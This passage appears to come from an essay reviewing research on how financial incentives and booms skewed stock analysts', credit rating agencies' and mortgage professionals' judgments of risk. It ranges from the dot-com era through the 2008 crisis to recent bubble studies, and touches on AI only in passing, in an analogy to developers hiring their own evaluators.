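Suppose an analyst rates a $50 share "strong buy", or 5, when the consensus is 4, and forecasts earnings of $1.90 when the consensus is $2.00. The recommendation is 1 point above the consensus and the forecast is below it by 0.2% of the share price, so the score is 1 plus 0.2, or 1.2. Analysts had a 62% chance of a positive score for a stock if their previous score for it was positive, and a 49% chance if it was not. Affiliated and unaffiliated analysts were about equally persistent.

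Malmendier and Shanthikumar conclude that strategic distortion was widespread, since 56% of the scores were positive. That conclusion seems too strong, because the median score was only 0.02 and random differences between recommendations and forecasts would make about half of the scores positive. The persistence and the contrast between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts are better evidence.

The test also cannot show what the analysts privately thought, because a forecast lowered to help a company beat expectations is no more candid than an inflated recommendation. It does support the conclusion that at least some of the bias lay in what analysts reported, so changing how they reported it, or to whom, could have made a difference.

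### Forecasts that results can soon contradict

Agrawal and Chen (2012), in *Analyst Conflicts and Research Quality*, examined more than 170,000 forecasts of quarterly earnings from 1994 to early 2003. They found that neither the accuracy nor the bias of these forecasts depended on how much of the revenue of an analyst's employer came from investment banking or from brokerage. This was true even for technology stocks and in the late 1990s, when the pressure on analysts should have been greatest.

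They attribute this to analysts' concern for their reputations. Investors can check a quarterly forecast against the company's results within months, and they will remember who got it wrong. A forecast of growth over three to five years is harder to hold against an analyst. In a further 38,000 long-term growth forecasts, analysts were more optimistic when their employers relied more heavily on brokerage commissions, but investment banking revenue still made no detectable difference.

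The null result is compatible with the general optimism that Bradshaw and colleagues found, because Agrawal and Chen were again comparing analysts at different banks with one another. Some analysts may also have raised forecasts to flatter a company while others lowered them so that it could beat expectations, and the two effects may have cancelled out. The contrast between quarterly and long-term forecasts suggests that financial incentives distort expert opinion less when events will soon test it, and estimates of rare or distant hazards seldom face such a test.

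### Whether investors saw through it

Biased opinions do less damage when readers correct for them, and Agrawal and Chen's 2008 paper found that investors did so on average. When an analyst raised a stock to "strong buy", the price rose less if the analyst's bank relied heavily on investment banking, and this held throughout the boom. When such an analyst downgraded a stock, the price fell further, presumably because investors took criticism more seriously from someone with a reason to withhold it. The recommended shares' performance over the following year was unrelated to the size of the conflict.

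Michaely and Womack's results suggest that investors did not discount underwriters' "buy" recommendations enough for newly listed companies. Investors reacted less to these recommendations than to those from other analysts, but the shares underwriters recommended still went on to do much worse. Newly listed companies have short public records, so investors may have had less information to check the analysts' opinions against.

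Prices can also conceal differences between investors. Malmendier and Shanthikumar used trade size to separate small investors (up to $20,000) from large ones (above $50,000). Large investors discounted recommendations, especially from affiliated analysts. Small investors, who were less able to judge the advice, were more likely to take it at face value. They tended to buy after any new recommendation, and they also bought after new earnings forecasts, whether the forecast had gone up or down.

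### Explicit ratings of risk

Recommendations and earnings forecasts are indirect evidence about risk. An analyst can, without contradiction, call a share both a good buy and a dangerous one if the possible gains are large enough. A forecast that is too high on average does suggest that the analyst gave too little weight to disappointing outcomes, but it doesn't show how widely the analyst thought results could vary. The clearest evidence would be explicit risk ratings for the same companies through the boom and the crash, compared with how much their share prices actually moved. None of the studies above made that comparison. They show that analysts' opinions of a company's prospects became more favourable than the facts warranted, but not whether analysts rated internet companies as safer as investment grew.

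### The 2003 settlement

In April 2003, ten of the largest Wall Street firms agreed to pay $1.4 billion to settle charges that they had issued optimistic research to win investment banking business. Under the agreement, known as the Global Research Analyst Settlement, firms had to base analysts' pay on the quality and accuracy of their research instead of the banking revenue it generated. Analysts could no longer join bankers on sales pitches, and research and investment banking had to have separate managers. Reports had to disclose whether the firm did banking work for the company they covered. The firms also had to fund $430 million of research from independent providers.

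Agrawal and Chen's 2012 paper cites a study by Kadan and co-authors, who found that underwriters' analysts gave less favourable and more informative recommendations after the new American rules on conflicts of interest. It is hard to attribute this change to the settlement alone, because the stock exchanges had already tightened their rules in May 2002 and the crash had given everyone reason to be more pessimistic. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that affiliated analysts were still more favourable than others after August 2001, by which time the scandal was already prominent in the press.

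There was much less reason to expect better earnings forecasts, because the accuracy of quarterly forecasts had not depended on the size of the conflict beforehand. Pressure on analysts may also have shifted from investment banking to brokerage commissions. During the boom, analysts whose employers depended more on commissions gave slightly less favourable recommendations than their peers, but after March 2000 they gave more favourable ones. Agrawal and Chen suggest that scrutiny of investment banking may have led analysts to look for other ways to bring in revenue.

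## Issuers choosing their own rating agency before 2008

Credit ratings, unlike stock recommendations, are explicit assessments of risk. A rating agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to miss payments, from AAA for the safest down to D for one in default. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. All three use the issuer-pays model, in which the seller of a bond pays the agency that rates it. Investors used to pay, but Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974.

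Rating agencies earned much more in fees during the housing boom, as banks turned mortgages and other loans into bonds that needed ratings. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro report in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2010) that Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. Much of the business came from a few clients. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals that the SEC examined, 12 arrangers accounted for 80%, so an agency that annoyed one of them could lose a lot of work.

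### How risky loans became AAA bonds

Suppose a bank pools two loans, each with a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. It sells two claims on the pool. The senior claim gets the first loan repayment that comes in, and the junior claim gets the second. The junior claim therefore fails if either loan defaults, while the senior claim fails only if both do. The chance of that depends on the correlation between the defaults:

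chance that both default = 0.01 + 0.09 × correlation

| Correlation between defaults | Junior claim fails | Senior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 19% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 (always together) | 10% | 10% |

The two failure rates always add up to 20%, because pooling only moves risk from one investor to another. An agency could know each borrower's risk exactly and still be wrong about the senior claim by a factor of ten if it misjudged the correlation between defaults. That correlation is hard to estimate during a boom, because few people default when house prices are rising everywhere, and the records contain little information about how many would default together in a slump.

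Real mortgage deals pooled thousands of loans. Subordination, the share of a deal that absorbed losses first, protected holders of the AAA bonds. If $850 million of a $1 billion deal was AAA, subordination was 15%. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, note that before the crisis 80–95% of a typical deal was AAA, even when the loans were subprime or "Alt-A" (a category between prime and subprime in which borrowers often gave little proof of income).

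Collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, applied the same method to pools of corporate loans, bonds or slices of earlier mortgage deals. The mortgage slices tended to fail together when house prices fell widely, so the correlation assumption mattered even more. To rate a CDO, an agency simulated defaults in the pool thousands of times and looked for a level of loss that the pool would almost never exceed. For a AAA rating over seven years, Fitch allowed a 0.08% chance of losses exceeding that level. If the level was 30%, up to 70% of the deal could be rated AAA.

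### Buying the best opinion

Issuers could show a deal to several agencies, see what rating each would give, and pay only for the ratings they liked. This practice, called rating shopping, makes published ratings too favourable even if every agency is honest and right on average.

Suppose a bond's true default risk is 5%, and each agency's estimate is equally likely to be 3% or 7%, independently of the others. With one agency, the published estimate averages 5%. If the issuer asks two agencies and publishes the lower estimate, the average falls to 4%, because both estimates are 7% only a quarter of the time. With three agencies, it falls to 3.5%. The bias comes entirely from the issuer's choice of which estimate to publish, since each agency's estimate is unbiased and honestly reported.

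To correct for rating shopping, an investor would need to know how many agencies the issuer had asked. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, admitted that there was "a lot of rating shopping" and that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal but not been hired to rate it. CDO arrangers also had free access to the agencies' software, so they could often predict a rating before asking for one.

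### Why a boom could lower standards

Agencies have long replied that inflating ratings would ruin their reputations, and that they would lose more in the long run than they gained in fees. Bolton and colleagues built a model in which this is sometimes true. An agency privately finds out, with some error, whether an investment is good or bad. Issuers pay only for favourable ratings. If an investment defaults after the agency knowingly overrated it, investors ignore the agency from then on. The agency therefore inflates its ratings when:

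fee > chance that its bad finding is right × chance that a bad investment defaults × value of its reputation

Suppose the agency's findings are right 90% of the time and its reputation is worth $10 million. If bad investments default 20% of the time, the expected cost of lying is $1.8 million, which is more than a $1 million fee. If a boom cuts the default rate to 5%, the expected cost drops to $450,000, and lying for the same fee becomes profitable.

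The fee also depends on how many investors take ratings at face value. Some pension fund managers, for instance, may have little reason to check a rating because their pay hardly depends on their fund's returns. Bolton and colleagues expect more investors to trust ratings this way during booms, which lets issuers sell overrated bonds at higher prices and agencies charge higher fees. They also found that two competing agencies can serve investors worse than a monopoly, since a second agency gives the issuer another chance to get a favorable rating.

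Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2010), in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, also find that ratings become less accurate during booms, but without assuming that anybody lies. In their model, an agency chooses how much to spend on analysts, and better-paid analysts miss fewer bad investments. During a boom, fees are high, mistakes rarely come to light and banks compete for the same staff, so the agency spends less on accuracy. Some anecdotes fit this model. Former agency employees told the *New York Times* that companies like Goldman Sachs offered analysts million-dollar packages at the height of the boom, and in October 2006 an S&P employee complained in an email of a "severe understaffing situation" that did not show up in the company's revenues.

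The result depends on the boom being temporary. If high fees will last, a good reputation is worth more, so the agency has a stronger reason to protect it. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro found that longer booms improve rating quality, while an agency that expects a recession soon will profit from its reputation now by issuing less accurate ratings.

The two models imply different remedies. In the first, the agency knows the risk and reports something else, so its internal documents should show the discrepancy. In the second, the analysts believe their ratings, so an investigation would find only that they had made too little effort.

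### Ratings above the agency's own model

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared one of the three big agencies' ratings of 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 with the output of the agency's own risk model. According to the model, an average of 63.4% of each deal qualified for AAA, but the agency gave AAA to an average of 75.5%. It had adjusted 84% of the deals upwards.

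Griffin and Tang found that good reasons for an agency to depart from its model, such as an experienced manager or outside insurance, explained almost none of the difference. By far the best predictor of a large adjustment was an unfavourable result from the model. In the fifth of deals where the model supported the smallest AAA share, that share was 42.6%, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth where the model supported the largest share, the agency added essentially nothing.

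The deals with the largest adjustments were more likely to be downgraded by July 2009, even among deals of the same type and year. If the adjustments had reflected good judgment, these deals should have held up at least as well as the others.

The adjustments were smallest in 2003 and 2004, then grew every year to an average of 18.2 points in 2007. Part of that growth came from changes in the deals. After accounting for the model's result and the type of CDO, Griffin and Tang found that adjustments were about 2 points larger in 2005 than in 2004 and earlier, 3 points larger in 2006 and 6 points larger in 2007. The adjustments had also been large in the sample's early years, though there were few deals then.

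The agency also departed from its published standards. Only 1.4% of the AAA-rated CDOs that closed before April 2007 met its stated limit on the probability of default for AAA. More than nine in ten met only the limit for AA, the next grade down. From about April 2007 new deals mostly complied, and Griffin and Tang found no announcement of a change. They estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standards, the bonds it called AAA would have averaged BBB, near the bottom of investment grade.

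Agencies seem to have raised some ratings to keep issuers' business, in addition to issuers shopping for favourable ones. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that agencies adjusted ratings upward when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient. They also found that AAA slices of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If issuers had merely been hiding unfavourable opinions, the slices with one rating should have done worse. Shopping may have mattered more for mortgage bonds, since Ashcraft and colleagues found that the few subprime deals rated by only one agency did unusually badly. But in more than 99% of the mortgage deals they studied, at least two agencies rated the senior bonds.

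### Mortgage ratings at the peak

Ashcraft and colleagues studied 3,144 subprime and Alt-A mortgage deals from 2001 to 2007, covering about 12 million loans. They asked whether the cushion below AAA kept pace with the loans' risk. For each half-year, they estimated a simple model of mortgage default using only data available to the agencies at the time, and calculated how large a cushion similar deals had needed in other periods.

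Standards became stricter between 2001 and the end of 2004. From early 2005 to mid-2007, when issuers were selling around 250 new deals a quarter, the cushion shrank by 13 percentage points for subprime deals and 3 points for Alt-A deals, after adjusting for risk. The average cushions over the whole period were only about 18% and 7%. The decline was not visible in the published figures because the agencies kept cushions roughly constant while borrowers' finances deteriorated and house price growth slowed.

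The ratings still contained information, since deals with larger cushions against losses generally had more defaults. But the agencies consistently rated deals too generously when many of the loans lacked proof of income. This was already true of deals from the early 2000s, so the crisis alone cannot explain it.

Ashcraft and colleagues are cautious about why standards fell. The agencies may have tried to look past short-term swings in house prices, but standards fell even with house price growth held fixed. They may have reacted slowly to data, since loans from 2003 to 2005 had few early defaults. Or they may have given in to the incentives that Bolton and colleagues describe. That explanation fits the timing of the decline, but it does not obviously explain why standards rose between 2001 and 2004, when the market was also growing.

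Evidence that agencies favored large clients points more directly to incentives. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) found that in 2004–2006 investors demanded higher yields on large issuers' mortgage bonds than on similar bonds from small issuers, and that the large issuers' bonds later lost more value. Some investors evidently suspected that the ratings were too generous, but they may still have trusted them too much. *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) concluded that prices followed ratings more closely than the ratings' ability to predict defaults justified.

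### When investors pay instead

The clearest test of the payment model comes from the early 1970s, when Moody's charged issuers but S&P did not. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings until S&P also began charging issuers, and then the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a full category. They rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, news about the borrowers cannot explain the change.

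Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that rating agencies became better at predicting defaults, relative to investor-paid agencies, after they started charging issuers. S&P might have been too harsh before, or might have put more work into the bonds that brought in the highest fees.

Later comparisons of issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies are mixed. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) found that Moody's, which issuers pay, was slower to identify default risk and ranked borrowers less accurately than the subscriber-paid agency Rapid Ratings. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared two issuer-paid agencies, S&P and Fitch, with the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while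 Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate, so agencies with the same payment model can evidently differ as much as agencies with different ones.

Making investors pay for ratings changes the direction of the pressure on raters but doesn't remove it, since an investor who already owns a bond may not welcome a downgrade. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a study in which people rating companies for investors were biased by their clients' positions, though less so when the company's investors were sophisticated.

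### Were the models poor or the ratings bent?

The agencies argue that they made an honest mistake about house prices, as did nearly everyone else. Moody's told the US Senate that it had raised its expected losses on subprime loans by about 30% between 2003 and 2006 and had repeatedly warned about lending standards. S&P said that it had assumed some decline in house prices, based on data going back to the Great Depression, but not one as steep as what occurred. The SEC examined over two million of the agencies' emails. In one, an analyst remarked that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it", but the SEC found only a few embarrassing emails.

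Honest error may explain a good deal of the ratings' failure. Ashcraft and colleagues built their default model with hindsight about the crisis, though not with later data, and it still predicted far fewer defaults than occurred in the last deals. Griffin and Tang ran the agency's inputs through their own simple simulation and got results broadly similar to those of the agency's model, so the model itself was conventional. But they took the agency's correlation assumptions as given, and an honest error in those could have been disastrous.

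AAA-rated mortgage bonds lost less than people often suppose, an average of 2.3% by 2013, according to *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*. CDOs did much worse, with only 37% of the AAA ratings in Griffin and Tang's sample still in place by July 2009.

Issuers also paid for corporate ratings, so payment by issuers cannot be the whole explanation. According to figures from Moody's data published in Review of Finance, 27% of A-rated structured bonds (those built from pools of loans) defaulted, compared with 0.5% of A-rated corporate bonds. Structured bonds were newer, harder to assess, and came from a few very valuable clients. Any of these differences could have made the same payment model more dangerous.

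A poor model does not explain why the agency so often overruled its own model in the issuer's favour, or why it did so most when the model was least favourable. Poor models are not always honest mistakes, either. Frank Raiter, who used to run S&P's mortgage ratings, testified that the company repeatedly delayed a new model with more loans and updated default histories, and never fully adopted it. He thought it would have made the riskiest deals unprofitable. Honest errors about house prices and correlation probably caused most of the damage, since no plausible amount of extra caution would have made the ratings adequate for what happened. Incentives more likely explain why standards slipped at the peak, when there was already evidence of rising risk.

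### The payment model since the crisis

In June 2008 the three agencies agreed with Andrew Cuomo, New York's attorney general, that issuers would pay up front for ratings of mortgage bonds, whatever the result. In Bolton and colleagues' model, upfront fees remove the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop for ratings unless they must also disclose every one they request. Such a disclosure rule would make equal sense for AI developers who hire their own evaluators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 exposed agencies to more legal liability, and new SEC rules made their past ratings easier to check. The US Senate had also voted for a board that would have ended ratings shopping on structured deals by assigning an agency to each one, but issuers still choose and pay their agencies.

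Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, examined company loans whose interest rate rises automatically if an agency downgrades the borrower. On a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney took out in 2005, a downgrade from A to A− would have cost the company up to $225,000 a year. Other downgrades would have cost nothing, because the contract set the same rate for several ratings. An agency that cares only about risk should ignore these differences in cost to the borrower.

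Agencies were about 26% less likely to downgrade a borrower in a given quarter when the cost of a downgrade to that borrower was one standard deviation higher. The pattern held when Herpfer and Maturana followed the same loan over time, so it is hard to attribute to the kind of company that signs such contracts. It also held after a sharp fall in commodity prices, when the affected borrowers could hardly have hidden their troubles. The banks that made the loans charged more where the conflict of interest was greater, but investors who bought the loans later did not demand the same compensation.

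S&P and Moody's reached large settlements with the US government over their pre-crisis ratings and promised to keep business concerns out of their work. Herpfer and Maturana found no weakening of the effect afterwards. It was roughly stable from 2001 to 2016, through the boom, the crash and the recovery, so at least in this market, agencies favoured the companies that paid them even without a boom.

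## Rising prices and sincere optimism among professionals

Stock analysts and rating agencies earned money by being favourable, and the cases of Henry Blodget and Jack Grubman showed that some privately knew better. Others may have believed what they published. It is hard to tell from the reports, because a sincere optimist and a cynic will publish much the same one, but they should behave very differently with their own money.

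### What mortgage managers did with their own homes

Cheng and colleagues studied the house purchases of 400 mortgage managers, drawn from the 1,760 people registered for the 2006 securitisation conference. The conference began about six months before the 20-city house price index peaked. Most of the managers were vice presidents or managing directors at banks, lenders and investment firms, and many worked on pricing mortgage bonds. The researchers deliberately included extra people from firms at the centre of the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers, Countrywide and AIG. They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts and with 400 lawyers of similar age and location to the managers.

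Property records showed which homes all 1,200 people bought and sold from 2000 to 2010, and who could have traded but didn't. A manager who expected a crash might have sold a home before it came. But moving is expensive and nobody knows when a bubble will end, so a worried manager might simply have avoided buying a second home or moving somewhere pricier. A more ambitious one might have bought early and sold near the top, and would have done better than someone who kept the same homes throughout. Managers who knew their bonuses would not last should have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes.

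| | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced, per 100 homeowners a year, 2004–2006 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Second homes bought and moves to pricier homes, per 100 homeowners a year, 2004–2006 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Return from trading homes, minus the return from keeping those owned in 2000 | −3.8% | −2.0% | −2.0% |
| Price of homes bought ÷ buyer's income, 2000–2003 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
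| Price of homes bought ÷ buyer's income, 2004–2006 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The managers showed none of the four signs. They added to their housing, most of all in 2005, when they made 12 second-home purchases or moves to a more expensive home per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age, trading homes cost the managers 2.7 percentage points more than it cost the analysts. That figure is conservative because it was calculated as if everyone had enough cash to buy their homes outright. When Cheng and colleagues halved that cash in their supplement, the gap doubled to about 5.5 points.

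Managers sold somewhat more homes than analysts in 2007 and 2008, but the extra sales came mostly from managers who had lost their jobs, so they are weak evidence of good timing. Managers who kept their jobs sold homes at nearly the same rate as analysts who kept theirs. Managers were also quicker to sell homes they had bought during the boom, which suggests that they had counted on incomes that didn't last.

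Rising incomes could explain some of the managers' extra home purchases, even if they knew about the bubble. The average income of managers buying homes was 37% higher in the boom than before it, compared with 16% higher for the analysts. But managers who foresaw a crash should still have spent cautiously relative to their incomes, and they did not. They also did not seem to be planning to leave their lenders with the losses. They typically borrowed about 80% of the price, as the analysts did, and they did not favour states where lenders find it hard to pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets. Some were probably buying to let, since they were more likely than the analysts to choose a condominium as a second home, though not one farther from home.

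The 161 managers who worked on the selling side of the mortgage-bond business did about 6 points worse on their home trades than the 239 on the buying side. Managers at the firms whose shares fell most in the crisis did almost 7 points worse than those at the firms that held up best. If the sellers had known that the bonds were bad, they should have been especially wary of housing. They apparently misjudged housing in their own trades as well as at work.

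These results make it hard to believe that most of the managers confidently expected a crash. They are weaker evidence that managers were more optimistic than other people. The difference in purchases between managers and lawyers could have been due to chance in each year of the boom. The gap between managers and analysts was already large in 2002, before the bubble as Cheng and colleagues date it. When they compared managers and analysts at the same 19 firms, the gap was small in 2004–2005, though larger in the two-year periods before and after.

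The test also can't detect moderate worry. Someone who saw a 20% chance of a crash might still have wanted a bigger house, just as someone who saw a 2% chance would have. That difference may not matter much to a home buyer, but it matters a great deal when judging whether a bond deserves a AAA rating.

Financial incentives may still have contributed to sincere optimism. Cheng and colleagues point out that badly designed incentives can distort what people believe, and that their results fit this explanation as well as an innocent mistake. A manager whose bonus depends on selling mortgage bonds has a reason to find the case for rising house prices convincing (experiments on self-serving belief test this more directly). This would explain the sellers' poor results, but optimistic people may also have been more willing to take selling jobs. Either way, Cheng and colleagues doubt that changing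 bankers' pay would be enough to prevent another crisis.

### Dangers that experts could describe

An expert can understand a danger well and still worry too little about it. In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008), Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues reviewed research notes that analysts had written before the crash. They found that the analysts had estimated reasonably well how much investors in subprime mortgages would lose if house prices fell, but had mistakenly considered such a fall very unlikely.

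Suppose an analyst correctly calculates that a pool of mortgages will lose 5% of its value if house prices keep rising and 20% if they fall. The senior bonds are protected against the first 15% of losses, so they lose money only if prices fall.

| Probability given to a fall in house prices | Expected loss on the pool | Chance that the senior bonds lose money |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.75% | 5% |
| 30% | 9.5% | 30% |

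The analyst's model of mortgage losses is equally good in both rows. The disagreement is entirely about one input, so someone who checked only the model would find nothing wrong.

A neglected risk is a bad outcome that experts can describe but treat as too unlikely to matter. Cheng and colleagues cite Michael Lewis's account of prominent traders who did not believe that house prices could fall across the whole country at once. They also quote Joseph Cassano of the insurer AIG, which had guaranteed mortgage CDOs. In August 2007, a year after house prices had peaked, Cassano told investors that it was hard "to even see a scenario within any kind of realm of reason" in which AIG would lose a dollar on them. Executives have a strong incentive to sound confident on earnings calls, so the remark is poor evidence of what Cassano believed. The research notes have the same weakness, since banks wrote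 them for clients. The home purchases were not meant to reassure investors or clients, and they also suggest that the optimism was sincere.

The design of the bonds may have discouraged people from examining their risks more closely. Cheng and colleagues mention a theory by Dang, Gorton and Holmström that issuers design debt to seem almost riskless so that nobody has much reason to investigate it. This makes the debt easy to trade, because buyers need not worry that sellers know more than they do. But it also means that few people are paid to check whether losses are as unlikely as they seem.

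Share prices offer another way to test whether investors neglect risk. If investors notice that a crash has become more likely, they should pay less for bank shares and so earn a higher average return. Baron and Xiong (2017), in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, found that after bank lending had grown rapidly in 20 developed economies, bank shares were more likely to crash but earned lower average returns. It is more plausible that investors did not see the danger than that they had become more willing to take risks, because after the largest expansions they could have expected higher returns from safe assets.

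### How good news makes losses seem unlikely

None of this explains why experts would neglect a risk during a boom in particular. One influential answer is diagnostic expectations, a model in which people overweight the outcomes that recent news has made more likely. The news is real and people are right to respond to it. They just respond too much:

distorted forecast = rational forecast + θ × (rational forecast − what was expected before the news)

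Here θ measures the overreaction, and a rational forecaster has a θ of zero. Suppose an analyst expected a share to return 5% over the next year, and then good news justifies an expectation of 10%. If θ is 1, the analyst's new forecast is 10 + 1 × (10 − 5), or 15%.

This mistake about the average outcome also affects how likely a bad outcome seems. Suppose the analyst knows that returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20%.

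| | Expected return | Chance of losing over 20% | Chance of losing over 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 5% | 10.6% | 1.2% |
| After the news, rational forecast | 10% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| After the news, distorted forecast | 15% | 4.0% | 0.3% |

The analyst's estimate of the chance of losing over 20% falls from 10.6% to 4.0%. The news justified a bit more than half of that fall, and the rest is bias. The estimate for the worse outcome falls proportionally more, to a quarter of what it was. An overoptimistic analyst will therefore underestimate the chance of the rarest disasters by the largest factor, even without having thought about them.

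The analyst might also be wrong about the standard deviation. Goetzmann and colleagues found that booms predict higher volatility. If the standard deviation has risen to 30%, the chance of losing over 20% is about 12%, even if the expected return really is 15%. An analyst who noticed the good news but not the extra volatility would report that the risk had more than halved when it had gone up.

In this model, experts' overconfidence during a boom also fades unless the news keeps getting better. Once the news is old, the analyst's earlier expectation has caught up with the rational forecast of 10%, leaving no difference to exaggerate. The forecast then drops from 15% to 10%, and the perceived chance of a large loss rises from 4.0% to 6.7%, even though nothing bad has happened.

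*Diagnostic bubbles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) models a market where investors overreact to news as they gradually learn what an asset is worth. Prices respond too little at first, then overshoot, then crash. The same model with rational investors doesn't produce this sequence. In the model, even quite mild overreaction can cause a large bubble when investors buy in order to resell, because each is betting partly on the next buyer's enthusiasm.

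*Long-Term Expectations and Aggregate Fluctuations* reports that when stock analysts raise their long-term forecasts of company profits, consumption, employment and wages tend to grow in the short term and then fall back. An economist who checked the analysts' optimism against the next few quarters of data would therefore find plenty of support for it.

Under diagnostic expectations, an independent observer who followed the same news would make the same error as someone with a stake in the outcome. A run of bad news would make forecasters too gloomy, and if a boom produced alarming news about a technology's hazards, the model would predict that experts overestimate those hazards. The model therefore gives no general reason to expect investment to make people calmer about physical harm.

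### Analysts' forecasts just before a crash

Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood (2025) looked for this kind of optimism in individual American shares in their working paper *Bubble Beliefs*. They collected 5,306 episodes between 1980 and 2023 in which a highly valued share soared and then crashed. Powell's *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger* (2026) reports that the share had to have at least doubled in a year, to cost more than five times the company's sales or book value per share, and then to lose at least half its value within two years. Klement's *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* adds that it also had to have doubled within the last six months.

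At the peak, analysts on average expected these shares to return another 52% over the following year, and only 7% of forecasts were for a loss. They expected long-term earnings growth of about 30% a year, roughly twice the market average. As prices rose, the most cautious forecasts rose along with the boldest. Powell says this left optimists and super-optimists but hardly any pessimists.

Some of this optimism had nothing to do with the boom. Analysts forecast an average return of 35% across all shares, far more than shares usually earn. Acadian's *A pessimistic take on optimistic growth forecasts* notes that since 1985 analysts have predicted average earnings growth of 13% for large American companies, while actual growth has been about 7%. The boom shares stood out because analysts expected a further 17 points of return from them. For the same reason, it is not very alarming that 83% of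 the analysts covering the world's seven largest companies rated them a "buy" in early 2026, although Powell's *Nobody warns you before a bubble bursts* treats the figure as ominous. "Sell" ratings were rare throughout the dot-com boom and the crash that followed.

The sample also has a serious selection problem. Stolborg and Greenwood chose these episodes because the shares crashed, and they could identify the peak only in hindsight, so anyone who forecast a gain at the peak was bound to be wrong. Suppose analysts predicted gains for 93% of all shares that had soared, and a third of those shares never crashed. The analysts would look very inaccurate in a sample of shares that crashed and fairly accurate in a sample of those that didn't, even though they had made the same forecasts in both.

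Stolborg and Greenwood also studied a wider sample that included run-ups without a crash, to see whether analysts' optimism helped to tell the two apart. The shares analysts were most excited about crashed more often, the opposite of what we would expect if analysts knew something useful. The abstract of *Bubble Beliefs*, reprinted in Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025), summarises the finding as "Optimism portends crashes". According to Powell, a one-standard-deviation increase in the long-term growth forecast was associated with a rise in the probability of a crash from 67% to 75%.

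This is much better evidence than the forecasts at the peak, because it does not depend on choosing the failures afterwards. The effect is modest, however. Two thirds of these shares would have crashed even at an ordinary level of optimism, so a cautious investor already had good reason to avoid them. The type of company may also explain part of the connection, because analysts tend to forecast the fastest growth for young companies with uncertain prospects, whose shares are more likely to halve for many reasons.

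Powell writes that the analysts believed their own forecasts. They may have, but the forecasts alone can't establish it, because the employers of analysts like these wanted business from the companies they covered. Short sellers are a useful check because they make money only if a share falls. At the peak, they had borrowed and sold about 5% of the shares in these companies, less than the market average, and the figure rose only after the crash began.

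The cost of borrowing the shares suggests that there were some sceptics. Lending fees were high throughout the run-up and jumped near the peak. If nobody had wanted to bet against these companies, borrowing their shares should have been cheap. Powell attributes the high fees to a shortage of owners willing to lend, which left some doubters unable to act. Others may have been afraid of betting too early. Klement reports that a quarter of the shares took more than a year after the peak to lose half their value, and a short seller would have been paying fees the whole time. Stolborg and Greenwood, however, think that sceptics were scarce, apart from a few cases visible in the lending market.

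Journalists seldom raised the alarm either, although they didn't have to borrow shares to do so. Fewer than 10% of articles about the companies used words such as "bubble" or "overvalued". Coverage of GameStop in 2021 was an exception, openly calling it a mania. Most of these crashes came without a warning, but warnings were rare, so this doesn't show what usually happens after one. To find out, somebody would need to compare run-ups that attracted warnings with run-ups that did not. Powell and Klement both infer that talk of a bubble is reassuring, and that AI shares were therefore safer when people were worrying about them, but this evidence doesn't support that inference.

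### Professionals who stayed sceptical

Rising prices do not persuade everyone. Powell describes research by Brunnermeier and Nagel, who found that hedge funds owned unusually large amounts of technology stock during the dot-com bubble. Their exposure peaked about six months before the crash, and they were skilful at selling individual shares before prices fell. On Powell's reading, these investors recognised the bubble and decided to profit from it. Buying an overpriced asset therefore does not prove that the buyer thinks it is worth the price. The mortgage managers could in principle have been doing the same thing with houses, but how badly their trading went suggests that they were not.

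The economist Dean Baker acted as Cheng and colleagues would expect of someone who foresaw the housing crash. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *These prophets of economic doom are worried about another collapse*, Baker describes selling a condominium in Washington in 2004 because prices looked too high. The sale was about two years early. He had also moved money out of shares a couple of years before the dot-com crash. The newspaper picked its subjects for having been right, so their records are weak evidence of how often such warnings succeed. But Baker did not work in mortgage finance, so people in the industry had at least as much information as he did and drew a different conclusion.

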